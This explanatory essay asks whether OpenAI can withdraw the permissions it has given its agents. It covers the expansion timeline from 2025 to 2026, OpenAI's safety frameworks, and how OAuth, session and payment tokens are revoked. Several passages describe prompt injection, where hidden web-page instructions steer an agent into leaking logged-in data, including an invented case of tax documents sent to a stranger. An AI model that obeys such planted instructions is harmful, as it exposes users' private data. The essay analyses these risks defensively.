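# Can permissions given to AI agents be withdrawn once merchants and developers depend on them?

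## What OpenAI's agents were allowed to do, 2025 to 2026

An AI agent is a program that acts for a person, for example by filling in a form or placing an order, whereas a chatbot only writes answers. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, released one of its first agents in January 2025. At first, its agents clicked through web pages for a small group of subscribers. By December 2026 they could sign in to sites with saved passwords, send messages, change files in other companies' software, buy things with a stored card (in the United States only) and keep working while the user was away.

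A permission is a kind of action that an agent may take for a user. A permission expansion lets agents take more kinds of action, act for more users, or act with less approval. OpenAI has expanded permissions in steps. It wrote in *Introducing Operator* (2025), the announcement of its first browser agent, that it wanted to start small, learn from what happened and then widen access. The argument for this approach, known as iterative deployment, depends on the company being able to correct a step that turns out badly.

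Integrators are merchants, developers and other firms whose products only work while OpenAI's agents keep their permissions. To withdraw a permission, OpenAI has to take it from integrators as well as from its own agents. How hard that is probably depends on the permission, because different permissions need different people's consent.

### How an agent uses a computer

Operator, the agent of January 2025, was a computer-using agent: it worked a web browser through the same screen, mouse and keyboard actions that a person uses. The model received a screenshot of the page, chose an action (click, type or scroll), received a fresh screenshot and chose again, until it had finished or got stuck, in which case it handed the browser back to the user. OpenAI made the model by combining the image understanding of GPT-4o, an earlier system, with reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards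 attempts that succeed. Operator needed no API, the dedicated channel through which one program exchanges data with another, so a website did not have to build anything for it. (OpenAI lined up partners all the same, among them DoorDash, Instacart, OpenTable and Uber.)

An agent's mistakes can take effect before the user notices them. A user can ignore a bad answer from ChatGPT, but an agent that misreads an instruction may already have ordered the wrong groceries. Tom's Guide drew much the same contrast in *OpenAI just launched Dots*. Agents also process web pages written by strangers, who can hide instructions in them. When OpenAI announced a web browser with ChatGPT built in, in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), it warned that such instructions could lead the agent to steal data from sites where the user was logged in, and that its safeguards would not stop every attack.

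Agents can also act without using the screen, through connected apps. OpenAI Academy's *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a connected app as an outside service, such as Gmail or Google Drive, that ChatGPT can fetch information from and write back to. OpenAI now packages these connections as plugins. The other company has to build something for this to work, so a software company that writes and maintains a ChatGPT plugin is an integrator, unlike a restaurant whose booking page Operator happened to fill in. This distinction has become a little less clear since 31 August 2026, when OpenAI's desktop browser began to support tools that a website's owner can publish on the page for agents to use.

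### Who has to agree to what

Reading a web page required the least consent. OpenAI had to offer the feature and the user had to start it. In Atlas, the user could also hide a page from ChatGPT with a switch in the address bar. OpenAI did not require the site's consent, although sites could still use the same obstacles they used against any automated visitor. When Operator met a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that tests whether a visitor is human, it passed the puzzle to the user.

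Letting an agent use the user's login is a larger grant, because the agent then acts as the user. With Operator, the user typed the password in a takeover mode, during which the system took no screenshots. The agent was supposed to get approval before it submitted an order or sent an email, and the user had to supervise it closely on email and financial sites. Atlas removed much of the need to type passwords, because its agent mode worked in the user's own browser, where the user might already be logged in to many sites. The user could also choose a logged-out mode. By December 2026, when OpenAI published *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an agent could fill in a login from the user's 1Password vault or ChatGPT's own password manager once the user approved. All of this depends very little on the site's consent, because the agent uses an account the site has already given to its customer.

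Connected apps bring in more parties. The user links an account, the app's provider authorises the link and decides what the account can reach, and in a company or school an administrator can rule the app out. OpenAI then controls how often the user sees an approval prompt. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings:

- always ask
- allow reading without asking
- allow low-risk actions
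- allow all actions

Some actions may need further review, including sending an email, deleting a file, changing who can see a document and making a purchase. The account-wide menu does not include "allow all actions", though individual apps may offer it.

Companies that connect their services to ChatGPT have little say over these prompts. Todoist, a to-do-list service with a ChatGPT plugin, tells its customers that the approval step before each change comes from ChatGPT and that Todoist has no setting for it. Todoist therefore relies on a permission whose terms OpenAI sets. OpenAI has been open about wanting more services to build on ChatGPT in this way. In October 2025, when it brought apps such as Canva, Zillow, Coursera and Spotify into ChatGPT, its head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told reporters that the product would come to feel more like an operating system (Field, 2025).

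Purchases also involve merchants and financial companies. Operator users entered card details by hand, and OpenAI had trained the agent to decline banking transactions. Instant Checkout, which let people buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT, required merchants to participate actively. It ran on the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard by OpenAI and the payments company Stripe that lets merchants share products with AI agents and take orders from them. Merchants paid a fee and buyers paid nothing extra, according to Hart and Welle (2025).

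ChatGPT Wallet, the later arrangement, stores a card once and gives the agent a substitute payment credential at checkout, so that neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card number. OpenAI built it with American Express, Chase, Mastercard and Visa. The substitute credential works only if the card companies honour it, so this permission, unlike the others, presumably depends on their consent. Shops can still refuse purchases by agents, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) warn that some websites may not support them.

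The main effect of background work is that users have to consent in advance, since they may not be watching when the agent does something they would want to stop. Early agents seldom raised this problem because automated tasks in Atlas tended to stop after a few minutes, as Ars Technica recalled in *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026). ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI introduced in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), could work on a project for hours, and its scheduled tasks could run once, at set times or in response to an event. OpenAI added auto-review, in which another AI model checks important actions in connected tools before they happen. Since 29 September 2026, a change inside a connected app can also start a task if the app's plugin supports it, which gives integrators a role in background work too.

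### The expansions, step by step

OpenAI sells ChatGPT in tiers, which largely determine who gets a new permission first. Individuals can choose Free, Go, Plus ($20 a month) or Pro (from $100 a month in late 2026). Team, Business, Enterprise and Edu are plans for organisations. Most rows below are based on OpenAI's own announcements. The Instant Checkout and apps rows rely on short news items by Hart and Welle and by Field, and the July 2025 row relies on OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025), a brief set of release notes.

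| Date | Expansion | Who could use it | Approval required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2025 | Operator: acts on websites in a browser of its own | Pro users in the US | User enters logins and card details; approval before orders and emails; close supervision on email and financial sites |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent: Operator's browser, plus research in connected sources | Pro, Plus and Team; Enterprise and Edu by 8 August | No specific approvals in the release notes |
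| 29 September 2025 | Instant Checkout: purchases inside ChatGPT | ChatGPT users, first with Etsy | User presses a buy button |
| October 2025 | Apps in ChatGPT | ChatGPT users | User links an account where the app needs one; prompts depend on settings (2026 rules) |
| 21 October 2025 | Atlas: acts in the user's own browser, including logged-in sites | Agent mode for Plus, Pro and Business, on macOS | User must watch on certain sensitive sites; logged-out mode optional |
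| 9 July 2026 | ChatGPT Work: long and scheduled tasks across apps, files and the desktop | Pro, Enterprise and Edu first on web and mobile, Plus and Business days later; every plan on desktop | User decides when the agent needs approval; auto-review of important actions |
| 29 September 2026 | Dots: always-on agents | Adults on Pro (outside the European Economic Area, UK and Switzerland) and Business Premium; Enterprise if an administrator switches it on | User's own rules, plus auto-review; read-only tools for unprompted work |
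| 13 November 2026 | ChatGPT Wallet: a dot pays with a stored card | Adults on Pro in the US with an eligible US card | User reviews each purchase and authorises it with biometrics |
| 2 December 2026 | Dots for Plus | Plus subscribers worldwide, now including the European Economic Area, UK and Switzerland | Dots' existing controls, with fewer repeat requests; approval for saved logins and for every Wallet purchase |

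OpenAI has since retired Operator, ChatGPT agent and Atlas, and has withdrawn Instant Checkout from merchants. Even so, its agents could do more at the end of 2026 than at any earlier date in the table.

Operator's user approved each important action as it came up, while a dot's user can decide much beforehand by writing rules. Approval for payments, however, seems to have become stricter. OpenAI announced that Operator "should ask" before submitting an order, so that safeguard depended on how well the company had trained the model. A Wallet purchase needs the user's face or fingerprint, which a misbehaving model cannot supply.

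OpenAI also expanded some permissions without launching a product. On 14 September 2026 it changed the default for new connections to health data, so that they follow the user's general setting for plugins. Unless the user has changed it, that setting is "allow low-risk actions", which lets ChatGPT use the health information where relevant without asking each time. It still asks before a sensitive action, such as emailing a training plan to a running partner. OpenAI's reason was that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to skip the prompts. That is a reasonable argument, but a default affects the people who haven't made a choice, and they now give consent by leaving the setting unchanged.

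### Dots

Dots, OpenAI's personal AI agents, have the broadest permissions the company has given its agents, and they keep working between conversations. OpenAI presented them at its developer conference on 29 September 2026, where its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared handing work to a dot with delegating to an engineer or a chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. At launch dots ran on GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's most advanced models, and by December 2026 they ran on a wider range of models.

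Each dot has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre, with its own browser. It stays separate from the user's laptop unless the user gives permission (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots*). The dot can sign in to websites with saved passwords that the system does not expose to the AI model (The Indian Express, *OpenAI’s Dots explained*). At launch it could connect to more than 4,000 apps (Bonifacic, *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, 2026). Two months later, *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (RTTNews, 2026) gave a figure of more than 10,000 plug-ins and services. The two counts may not measure the same thing, but the number of possible integrators is clearly in the thousands.

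A dot can also start work that nobody has requested, which OpenAI calls proactive research. During this research, the dot's app tools are read-only. It can look through connected apps for something useful to do, but it cannot send a message, edit anything or operate a browser or computer. It needs the user's approval to go further. Tom's Guide reported that one early tester's dot found he had forgotten to invoice a publication, drew up the invoice and sent it after he approved it.

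OpenAI sets that read-only limit and also leaves certain sensitive jobs, such as changing a password, to the user. Within those limits, users decide much of what a dot may do. They choose which apps it may reach and write custom rules for which actions it may take alone, which need approval and which are forbidden. Auto-review then checks any action that could affect an account or share information against the user's instructions and OpenAI's safety requirements. Because users can change their rules, two people on the same plan may have agents with quite different permissions.

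The release of 2 December 2026 loosened several of these terms. It turned dots on by default for Enterprise customers, for whom they had previously been off. OpenAI reported that dots had become less likely to ask again for permission the user had already given, but that they still checked before important actions. The release also let users see everything their dot was working on and stop tasks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, but they must delete the whole dot to clear the context it has retained.

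By then ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers, on RTTNews' figures. Which of these steps could OpenAI still take back?

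## What counts as withdrawing a permission

For OpenAI, withdrawing a permission could mean closing a product, barring its agents from a kind of action, or trying to repair what they had already done. It might be able to do one of these without the others, and its argument for expanding permissions in stages depends on which it can do.

### What OpenAI has promised

In its main statements on iterative deployment, OpenAI implies that it can correct a stage that goes wrong. It doesn't promise to undo one.

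The idea is prominent in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to release less powerful versions first, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. It argued that most expert predictions had been wrong so far, so it preferred to learn and adjust through rapid feedback rather than plan without it.

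A second shot could mean going back and trying again, or leaving the first version in place and improving the next one. OpenAI came closest to the first meaning when it called for public standards on when a developer should "pull a model from production use", though it did not propose one. It also wrote that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, which seems to be mainly about future releases.

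OpenAI gave another reason for stages in *Our approach to AI safety*, arguing that society must have time to adjust to increasingly capable AI. But adjusting to an agent includes building products on it and reorganising work around it, so the better people adapt to a permission, the more they lose if OpenAI withdraws it.

OpenAI restated its position in early 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, so it treated early systems with great caution and at first held back the language model GPT-2 over fears of malicious use. It now expected a series of gradually more useful systems, and thought the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one. The post includes a commitment that humans must be able to "deactivate capabilities as needed", but this concerns AI that runs outside central infrastructure, for example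 on personal devices, and OpenAI gave no conditions for deactivation. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI said it would work hard to reduce them so that people could still have the benefits, for example by limiting the model to trusted users.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's procedure for AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, sets out a process through which OpenAI could withdraw a deployment, but does not require it to do so in response to any finding. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board "may reverse a decision". The framework uses the word "rollback" only for changes to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

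The framework also has little to do with most agent permissions. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent that leaks one customer's inbox does far less harm than that. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, sets a lower threshold, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. In that document, OpenAI commits to "mitigate and contain" incidents and then fix their root causes. OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks might no longer hold. Those conditions could serve as triggers for withdrawal, though OpenAI presents them only as part of a written justification.

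The wording may change. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### The argument in four premises

Suppose a defender of iterative deployment does want to say that stages are safe because OpenAI can go back. The argument needs four premises:

1. Detection: problems show while the stage is still small.
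2. Power: the deployer can switch the permission off.
3. Willingness: the deployer will switch it off although others lose by it.
4. Effect: switching it off ends the hazard.

If all four conditions hold, a bad expansion does limited harm, but that conclusion no longer follows if any one of them is false. If OpenAI doesn't detect the problem in time, the harm is already large when it finds out. If it is unable or unwilling to act, a known problem continues. If it acts but the action doesn't work, the hazard remains.

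An argument that depends on four premises can be weak even if each is likely. If each had a 90% chance of holding and they were independent, all four would hold only about 66% of the time. They probably aren't independent. When OpenAI finds a problem late, more merchants and developers have had time to build around it, so weak detection can also make OpenAI less willing to withdraw the permission.

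There is some evidence that releasing an agent in small stages helps detect problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The company saw new kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had missed, paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests. But a small stage may not attract the same attackers as a large one, because a criminal gains little by planting hidden instructions on web pages for an agent that hardly anyone uses. Stages also have to last long enough for problems to appear, and OpenAI expanded dots from Pro to Plus subscribers in about two months.

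The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, rejects learning by deployment when the risk is human extinction. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to build it safely. Nobody can learn from an extinction and then correct it. This seems right about extinction, but the argument is much weaker for an agent that orders groceries, since people survive almost all of its failures and can learn from them.

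The safest premise is probably that OpenAI has the power to withdraw a permission, at least on its own systems. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, which lets OpenAI stop a research job from producing further model output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Control Room covers research, but OpenAI said that its systems for serving outside customers were more centralised and already had ways to take down a model. Withdrawing one permission, however, requires more precision than taking down a whole model. OpenAI needs to stop the agent from, say, sending email while everything else keeps working, and some of the credentials involved belong to other companies.

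OpenAI's willingness to withdraw a permission is harder to judge. Its Safety Advisory Group tries to recommend actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. This is sensible and would please integrators, but it favours the smallest change that might work over a full withdrawal. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, argued that the 2025 post subtly tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Brundage was talking about release, but if OpenAI demanded the same standard of proof before a withdrawal, it would leave a permission in place long after suspicions arose.

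There is evidence, however, that OpenAI will accept losses for safety. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused some training and research, at great cost and with delays. But those losses fell mainly on OpenAI, whereas withdrawing a permission would also impose losses on merchants and developers, who could complain, sue or move to a competitor.

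Competition may also make AI developers less willing to withdraw permissions. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another AI developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, announce the change, and judge that it does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. This rule is for severe risks, but the same pressure exists for ordinary permissions because users who lose a shopping agent at OpenAI can find one elsewhere.

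The effect premise is false for some harms. OpenAI tracks a capability under its Preparedness Framework only if, among other criteria, the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", so it requires safeguards before it releases such a system. Everyday permissions raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Withdrawing an agent's permission to send email, for example, doesn't make recipients forget what it already sent.

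A defender of the claim that permissions can be withdrawn could settle for less than full withdrawal. OpenAI can correct forward, which means keeping the permission and adding a safeguard that removes most of the danger. For example, if agents keep emailing the wrong people, OpenAI can make them show each message to the user before sending it. The defender's argument then no longer requires OpenAI to be very willing to hurt integrators, because they keep most of what they built. OpenAI must still be able to detect the hazard, but instead of the power to switch the permission off, it needs the ability to build a safeguard that ends the hazard.

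I think this is the better version of the argument, and it is closer to what OpenAI has written. For example, the first version of the Preparedness Framework credits iterative deployment with improving the company's safety infrastructure (OpenAI, 2023).

Correcting forward fails when nobody knows a good enough safeguard. OpenAI's warning about Atlas suggests that hidden instructions in web pages may be such a case. The company then has to accept the remaining risk or switch something off while it looks for a safeguard. *Deployment corrections* (2023), a paper on incident response for advanced AI models, explores contingency plans for when risk management before release falls short.

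### What the ability to go back is worth

Economists studied a similar problem long before AI agents existed. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area when its future value is uncertain. If the development is irreversible and better information will arrive later, waiting has a value, which economists call quasi-option value, that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. Claude Henry (1974) similarly found in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

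Suppose a new permission brings benefits worth 10 in its first year. After that, it has an 80% chance of bringing a further 50 and a 20% chance of causing losses of 100. At the end of the first year, everyone learns which outcome it will be.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never grant it | none | 0 |
| Grant it now, with no way back | 10 + 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 | 30 |
| Wait a year, then grant it only if it is safe | 0.8 × 50 | 40 |
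| Grant it now and withdraw it if it is harmful | 10 + 0.8 × 50 | 50 |
| Grant it now and, if it is harmful, add a safeguard that cuts the loss to 20 | 10 + 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 20 | 46 |

Granting the permission with no way to withdraw it looks better than never granting it, but waiting is better still. The ability to withdraw adds 20 and makes early release the best choice. Correcting forward does almost as well here, and it beats waiting as long as the safeguard brings the loss below 50.

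The example assumes that a company learns as much by waiting as by releasing, which OpenAI disputes. If the company learned nothing by waiting, it would face the same gamble a year later, without the first year's benefits. Waiting would then be worth 20, less than even an irreversible release. A small release that taught the company as much as a large one would be better than either, which is why detection matters so much. The example also assumes that withdrawal causes no losses and that all other losses come after the first year. Early release is less attractive if withdrawal does cause losses, or if harm happens before OpenAI notices.

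### Ending a permission and undoing its effects

Aviel Verbruggen's *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (2013) separates two ideas that are easy to confuse. For AI agents, a permission could be called revocable if OpenAI can cancel it, and its effects reversible if someone can restore what the agent changed. Either can be true without the other. OpenAI could stop its agents from deleting files and still be unable to recover the files they had deleted. A shop could refund a mistaken order while the agent that placed it kept its permission to buy.

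A withdrawal is any change after which an agent may no longer take an action it was allowed to take before. Sending an email without the user's approval and sending it with approval count as different actions, so adding an approval step is a small withdrawal. Correcting forward can therefore involve a withdrawal.

A rollback is a withdrawal the company makes because it found a problem. A pause is a withdrawal the company intends to end once some condition is met. The same change can be both. For example, after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI stopped many research jobs and then decided job by job which could safely resume.

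Replacement is different, because a product ends but its permissions continue in a successor. The old name disappears, and the hazard may not.

Revocation means making a credential, such as a login token, stop working. Revoking a token may not withdraw a permission for long, because the user can sign in again. OpenAI can also withdraw a permission by blocking an action while the token remains valid. The agent's earlier actions may have lasting effects, such as orders, messages and copied data.

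### Five questions to ask about a change

Five questions are enough to sort most cases:

1. Did the set of allowed actions shrink?
2. For whom?
3. For how long?
4. Because of a problem?
5. What remained?

A company often adds and removes permissions in the same release. The release counts as a withdrawal if it disallows at least one action that was previously allowed, even if it increases the total number of allowed actions. For example, an update that lets agents book flights but stops them from sending money is both a withdrawal and an expansion.

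The answer to the fourth question affects how much a case can prove. Closing an unpopular feature shows that a company can switch something off, but shows little about whether it would close a popular one that turned out to be dangerous. Companies don't always give their reasons, so a "no" to this question often means only that nobody has reported a problem.

Three invented cases show how the questions apply. In the first, a company closes a browser agent called Scout and gives the same users the same abilities under the name Guide. In the second, a company removes a buy button from its chatbot because few people used it, but the company's agent can still visit a shop's website and pay with a stored card. In the third, hidden instructions on a web page cause an agent to send a user's tax documents to a stranger, and the company permanently ends its agents' access to email.

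| Question | Renamed product | Removed button | Access ended after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the set shrink? | No | Yes, by one way of buying | Yes |
| For whom? | Nobody | Mainly shops that had built for the button | All users, and developers who relied on email access |
| For how long? | Does not apply | Indefinitely | Permanently |
| Because of a problem? | No | No, because of low use | Yes |
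| What remained? | Every permission | The permission to pay | The stranger's copy of the documents |
| Result | Replacement | Withdrawal of a route | Rollback with lasting effects |

Small changes to the facts can alter these answers. If Guide were available only to paying customers, Scout's free users would have lost something, and the change would be a withdrawal for them.

When the company removed the button, the shop lost a sales channel that it had paid developers to build, but the buyer's agent could still spend the buyer's money. If the company had removed the button because agents kept ordering the wrong size, the removal would count as a rollback. The effect premise would still fail, because an agent could make the same mistake on the shop's own website.

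After the leak, the company met the detection, power and willingness premises. The rollback protects every user whose documents are still private, but it doesn't help the user whose documents the stranger already has. Only a safeguard in place before the leak would have helped that user.

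## How an agent's access is switched off, and what remains

The power premise looks safe as long as OpenAI only has to block an action, such as sending an email, on its own servers.

Even if OpenAI blocks an agent, anyone who has copied a login token can still use it to open the user's mailbox until someone revokes it. Users, merchants and app providers can't operate OpenAI's block, so they have to cut off an agent through its credentials if they want to do it without OpenAI's help.

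A block can also leave an agent with another way to get the same information. OpenAI warns that controls on what an app can do don't necessarily restrict synced data, the content ChatGPT has already pulled in from the app. An administrator who stops ChatGPT from searching the company's files may therefore find that it still answers questions about them.

### Connected apps

Connections between ChatGPT and services such as Gmail typically use OAuth, a standard that lets one service give another limited access without sharing the user's password. The connected service issues OpenAI an access token and a refresh token. OpenAI sends the access token with each request, for example to read the inbox. When that token expires, OpenAI uses the refresh token to get a new one without asking the user again. Ending access for good therefore means revoking the refresh token.

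Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, set out the standard procedure:

1. OpenAI sends the token to the provider, along with proof of its own identity.
2. The provider checks that it issued the token to OpenAI.
3. The provider invalidates the token.
4. If it was a refresh token, the provider should also invalidate the access tokens that came from the same grant, if it is able to.

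The token is supposed to stop working immediately, but some of the provider's servers may receive the revocation later than others. If the provider's revocation service is temporarily down, OpenAI has to assume the token still works and try again to revoke it.

The larger gap is in the fourth step. The standard requires providers to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends it for access tokens. Some access tokens are reference numbers that the mail server looks up every time, so a revocation takes effect at the next request. Others are self-contained, meaning they contain their own permissions and the mail server accepts them without looking them up. A self-contained token can keep working after the user disconnects the app, unless the provider has built its own way to notify the mail server. If the token lasts an hour, someone with a copy could keep using it for up to an hour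 after the user disconnects the app.

According to OpenAI, a user can remove an app's access by disconnecting it, and a workspace administrator can do so by disabling it. The app's provider can also invalidate tokens to counter a threat, shutting out OpenAI's agents whether or not OpenAI agrees. The standard requires companies in OpenAI's position to handle this at any time.

SealMetrics, an analytics service that customers can link to ChatGPT, says a revoked app loses access within a minute and needs new authorisation to reconnect. This is a small company's description of its own read-only connections, so it may not be typical.

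Users can easily choose the wrong control. Changing how often ChatGPT asks for approval does not disconnect an app or revoke its access. For workspaces, OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes separate controls for installing a plugin and for giving access to the underlying app. Disconnecting an account ends only future access through that connection. OpenAI notes that other accounts and administrator-managed sync connections can stay active.

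### Browser sessions and saved passwords

When an agent signs in to a website, the site gives its browser a cookie, a small piece of data that marks later requests as coming from a logged-in user. The agent stays logged in until the session expires or the site ends it.

OpenAI runs the virtual machine that a dot browses from, so it can presumably delete the cookies there or shut the machine down. The dot then loses its login, but the site may still accept a copy of the cookie. Only the site can end the session, usually when the user logs out. Changing the password stops anyone from signing in with the old one, but sites differ in whether it also ends open sessions. Deleting a password from ChatGPT's password manager leaves both the session and the password valid.

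OpenAI's browser, Atlas, was due to stop working on 9 August 2026, but the shutdown would not by itself log users out of the websites they had signed in to. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* said users could export cookies where available, and asked administrators to remind users that cookie and session files were sensitive. OpenAI also told users that they could not import active sessions into another browser. That makes accidents less likely, but a skilled thief might still be able to use the files.

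Users can also end their ChatGPT sessions, which matters if a stranger has got into the account and can give the agent instructions. Other sessions may take up to 30 minutes to end, according to OpenAI's *How do I log out of all of my devices?* OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT* states that users can end sessions one at a time, unless they sign in through an organisation's single sign-on. Ending a ChatGPT session doesn't log the agent out of a shop, because that session is with the shop.

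### Payment tokens

ChatGPT Wallet and ACP, the standard behind Instant Checkout, both give the merchant a token in place of the user's card, but they differ in who issues the token and where it works.

An ACP token can be used for only one order. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the buyer chooses a payment method in ChatGPT, and OpenAI sends the card details to the merchant's payment provider with an "allowance" that specifies the merchant, checkout session, currency, maximum amount and expiry time. The provider returns a token with those limits, and OpenAI passes it to the merchant to complete the sale. In *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), the launch announcement for Instant Checkout, OpenAI promised shoppers that tokens would work only for specific amounts and merchants.

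OpenAI's specification lists an operation for creating a token but none for cancelling one, so it seems to rely on the token's limits and expiry time. In Stripe's version, the agent's side can revoke a token at any time, according to *Process payment credentials from an agent*. Stripe then notifies both sides, and the seller can't create a payment with the revoked token. Tokens that aren't revoked still expire, and the sample in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* does so 24 hours after its creation.

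Stripe has also added a way to end the whole relationship between an agent and a seller. When an agent issues its first token to a seller, Stripe automatically creates an agreement between them. Either party can end it at any time, according to Stripe's *Adds the Orchestrated Commerce Agreements API to manage relationships for agentic commerce* (2026). OpenAI could use this to drop a fraudulent shop, or a shop could drop OpenAI's agents, without revoking tokens one by one.

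Saving the payment method is one way around the single-order limit. Stripe's token has an optional field to signal that someone intends to save the method and reuse it when the customer is at the checkout. If a shop does save it, the payment method will probably stay in the shop's records after the token ends.

With Wallet, the card network issues the token only after the user approves a purchase. The token has its own card number, security code and expiry date, as Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) explains, and it works in a shop's existing checkout. Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card* describes it as single-use.

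Under this design, the user can decline to approve a purchase, OpenAI can stop requesting tokens, the network can refuse to issue one, and the bank or the shop can turn the payment down. Visa also planned in June 2026 to tie each card credential in ChatGPT to a specific agent and authorise payments in real time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. A bad agent's credential could then presumably stop working without affecting the user's physical card.

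Wallet may become harder to stop. OpenAI expects that users will eventually approve purchases in advance, within a spending limit, category or period, according to The Paypers. Business Today implied that users can already do some of this, but also reported that they must approve every purchase. At present, an agent can't spend if the user does nothing, but with advance approval it could keep spending until somebody stepped in.

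### The key that identifies the agent

Agents also carry a credential that identifies them to websites but doesn't give them access to accounts. OpenAI's 2025 ChatGPT agent, since retired, signed each web request using a standard called HTTP Message Signatures. It signed with a private key, and the website could check the signature with the matching public key. Each request also included a line naming ChatGPT as the source. Web Bot Auth applies this method to bots in general, and when Wallet launched, OpenAI asked shops to set their firewalls to recognise Web Bot Auth signatures.

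A website can stop trusting the signature at any time, and this takes effect as soon as its firewall applies the new rule. OpenAI can also stop using a key or replace it. How soon this affects websites probably depends on how long they keep an old copy of the public key.

Withdrawing the key would be a poor way to stop an agent, because an agent can browse without signing its requests. The 2025 agent's requests could also carry a generic label like the one Chrome sends, so without signatures, shops that wanted to keep agents out would have had more trouble telling those requests from a person's. If OpenAI wants to help websites refuse its agents, it should keep signing their requests.

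The signature identifies the sender as ChatGPT but doesn't distinguish browsing from buying. A shop that wants to let agents browse but not buy has to enforce that itself, for example by refusing signed requests at the checkout.

### Why expiry helps

A refresh token is a standing credential that generally works until somebody revokes it. Whoever revokes it has to know the token exists and reach the server that accepts it. If the server is down or the list of tokens is incomplete, access continues.

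When a credential expires by itself, OpenAI only has to stop requesting new ones, so a failed revocation matters less. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest short-lived access tokens to limit how long access can outlast a revocation. But this works only if someone also revokes the refresh token. Otherwise the agent's side can keep replacing expired access tokens.

Short-lived access tokens increase traffic between servers, and payment tokens that need fresh approval each time interrupt the user more often. Those interruptions also make the permission easy to withdraw, so a company that removes them for convenience gives up some control.

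### The arithmetic of delay

Some invented numbers show how much a slow withdrawal matters. Suppose 200,000 people use an agent that takes half an action an hour for each of them. Together, the agents take 100,000 actions an hour. If OpenAI needs three hours to stop them, they take another 300,000 actions after it has decided to act:

200,000 users × 0.5 actions an hour × 3 hours = 300,000 actions

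| Time needed to stop | Further actions |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | about 1,700 |
| 30 minutes | 50,000 |
| 3 hours | 300,000 |
| 24 hours | 2,400,000 |

Most of these actions would be harmless. If one in 1,000 did damage, a three-hour delay would cause 300 harmful actions.

Token expiry can cap the number of actions agents take after their access is switched off. Suppose every agent depends on a token that lasts one hour, and OpenAI stops renewing them. If the tokens were issued at evenly spread times, the average one has half an hour left, so the agents would take about 50,000 more actions even if nobody manages to revoke any tokens.

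Single-use payment tokens also limit the damage by capping the number of purchases agents can make before OpenAI cancels the tokens. If 2,000 users have approved a purchase that hasn't yet gone through, the agents can make at most 2,000 more purchases, whether cancellation takes a minute or a day.

The calculation leaves out the harm done before OpenAI decides to act. If nobody notices the problem for two days, the agents will have taken 4.8 million actions by then, and a three-hour stop brings the total to 5.1 million. Cutting the three hours to one minute would reduce that total by only about 6%. Faster detection would help much more in this example, though a faster switch, like the 35-second one OpenAI has for research jobs, is still worth having.

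### What one user can repair

For example, a user might link a mail account, let a dot sign in to a shop with a saved password, and store a card in Wallet. The dot then emails a price quote to the wrong client, copies a contract from the inbox into a chat, and orders a $120 coat in the wrong size, which the user approved without reading the details. The user wants to shut off all of the dot's access.

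| Step | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the mail account | Reading and sending mail through that connection | The quote in the client's inbox; the contract in the chat |
| End the shop session and change the password | Using the shop account | The order |
| Remove the card from Wallet | New Wallet purchases with that card | The charge for the coat |
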